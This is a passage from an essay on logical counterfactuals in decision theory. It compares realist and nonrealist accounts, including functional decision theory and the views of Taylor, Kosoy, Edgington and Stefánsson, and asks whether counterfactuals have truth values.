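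- Leong's agent chooses between imagined universes, and he thinks that people can understand counterfactuals only by using them.
- Demski's agent has a counterfactual expectation even for an action it is certain it won't take.
- Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein's agent needs a conditional expectation for each act she might perform.
- Kosoy's agent has a prediction for every policy, although it follows only one.

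The list shows that choosing requires some way of representing alternatives, but not that logical counterfactuals have correct answers. Most of these alternatives are consistent, or at least not known to be inconsistent. Demski, and at times Leong, allow an agent to consider inconsistent ones, but neither thinks they have a single correct description that every agent must find.

A realist can ask what is wrong with an agent that always takes the five and whose beliefs all fit together. The natural answer is that its belief about the ten is false. A nonrealist can agree, because it is an ordinary fact about the universe's program that it returns 10 when given "ten" as an input. But stating this fact requires treating the agent's choice as an input from outside the universe, and Demski and Garrabrant objected that drawing that boundary is most of the problem. The realist's argument therefore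 identifies a remaining problem, but it doesn't establish that only a theory of logical counterfactuals could solve it.

### A barrier for the realist

Taylor's main reply is that a complete theory of incoherent worlds faces an obstacle in principle that her alternatives don't, because enough reasoning about such a world always reaches a contradiction. In the imagined world where A returns Y, the robot can run A and get X. The better the robot reasons, the sooner it reaches the contradiction, so the earlier its reasoning has to be cut off under the theory.

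Yudkowsky and Soares give two answers. The first compares an agent's hypothetical scenarios to notes on scratch paper, which are temporary and can leave out almost everything. The second is that a graph recalculating only what lies downstream of F never reaches the step where the robot runs A, so it doesn't explode. These answers avoid the barrier but give up part of the realist picture, because scratch notes have to be useful rather than true. They keep the realist claim that the graph can be accurate, meaning that there is a fact about what depends on F.

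They also answer that causal decision theory has the same problem. A deterministic agent can take only one action, just as a function can return only one output, so any principled objection to imagining a different output also applies to imagining a different action. The comparison is fair to causal theorists who hold the past and the laws fixed, but less fair to those who let the past differ, because a different past could have led to another action, whereas no past could make A return Y.

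The graph is also difficult to learn. One can test whether two calculators compute the same function by giving both other sums, and if they always agree, that is good evidence that they will agree on the next one. But nobody can change what 6288 + 1048 equals and watch what follows. Experiments can show that a predictor tracks an agent's choices, and Taylor's and Kosoy's agents can use this information without also needing a claim about what would follow from a false sum.

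### Which algorithm is it?

Functional decision theory also assumes that there is a fact about which function a physical system computes. Suppose a device has two inputs and one output, each a high or low voltage, and the output is high exactly when both inputs are high. If high voltage means "true", the device computes "and". If low voltage means "true", it computes "or", since the output is then true whenever at least one input is. The voltages alone don't determine which reading is correct.

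This matters because an agent is supposed to imagine its opponent changing along with it only if both compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are agnostic about what computations and logical objects are. They describe a dependence that weakens as the predictor's model gets worse, but they don't give a way to measure it. A realist can reply that the payoffs settle how to interpret some of the physical states. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is whatever gives the other player 10, regardless of how anyone labels the voltages. This fixes the meaning of the outputs but not of everything that happens before them, and it doesn't determine how close a rough model must come to count as computing the agent's function.

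The objection is weaker against Taylor's nonrealist, which believes only that C's observations and actions match its own under a particular correspondence, a belief it can check by acting. It is also weaker against Kosoy's learner, which needs to know only how its policies relate to their results. It is stronger against policy-dependent source code, which assumes that the robot's body runs the program that the robot reads.

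### Truth values outside decision theory

Philosophers face a similar choice over counterfactuals that don't involve programs or predictors. Suppose 90% of the red balls in a bag have a black spot, and you don't pick a red ball. It seems 90% likely that if you had picked one, it would have had a spot. But on Lewis's account, the conditional is true only if you get a spotted ball in all the closest worlds where you pick a red one. In some of those worlds you get one without a spot, so anyone who knows what is in the bag should be certain the conditional is false.

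Dorothy Edgington (2008) concludes in *Counterfactuals*, an address to the Aristotelian Society, that counterfactual conditionals don't state facts. When we judge one, we judge how likely its second half is, supposing its first half is true, usually from the standpoint of an earlier time. Even if determinism is true, there is no fact about what would have happened if you had picked a red ball. The past and the laws of nature ensured that you didn't, so supposing that you did already departs from them, and nothing determines exactly how your hand would have moved.

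Counterfactuals without truth values can still be useful. If a plane has crashed and a friend who was due to be on it walks in, you can reason that she must have missed it, because she would be dead if she had caught it. This reasoning holds the crash fixed, even though it was very unlikely beforehand. Edgington accepts that her theory, like Lewis's, has to specify what to hold fixed, even though hers gives up truth values.

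Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, thinks that there are basic counterfactual facts, which he calls counterfacts, and that what actually happens doesn't determine them. On his view, if nobody ever tosses a certain fair coin, there is still a fact about whether it would have landed heads, although nobody could find it out. He represents a possibility as a pair of worlds, the actual one and the one that would have been actual under the supposition, and allows the same actual world to be paired with different second worlds. He accepts the odd consequence that if you never drop a plate, there is a fact about exactly how you would have dropped it.

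Stefánsson rejects Edgington's view because he finds it hard to understand how a conditional can have a probability if it can't be true, and because he thinks that our beliefs about counterfactuals aim at truth. Yet he recommends much the same degrees of belief. Someone's confidence in "if A had happened, B would have" should equal the chance of B given A, averaged over the chances they think possible:

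Cr(if A, B) = Σ Cr(CHᵢ) × Chᵢ(B | A),

where CHᵢ is the hypothesis that Chᵢ gives the correct chances. If you are equally unsure whether 90% or 70% of the red balls have spots, you should be 80% confident that a red ball would have had one. Stefánsson also notes that one could read his pairs of worlds as a convenient way to represent a person's hypothetical beliefs.

Which view is right therefore makes little difference to an agent choosing from the bag. For a robot that knows A returns X, neither view supplies a probability. Stefánsson gets his evidence about chances from similar cases, such as other plates that people have dropped, but no fixed program has ever returned something else on the same input. His formula allows conditional chances to be basic, so a chance given that A returns Y might exist, but the robot could not estimate it. On Edgington's view, the robot could go back to the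 probabilities it had before it ran A, which the nonrealist also tells it to remember.
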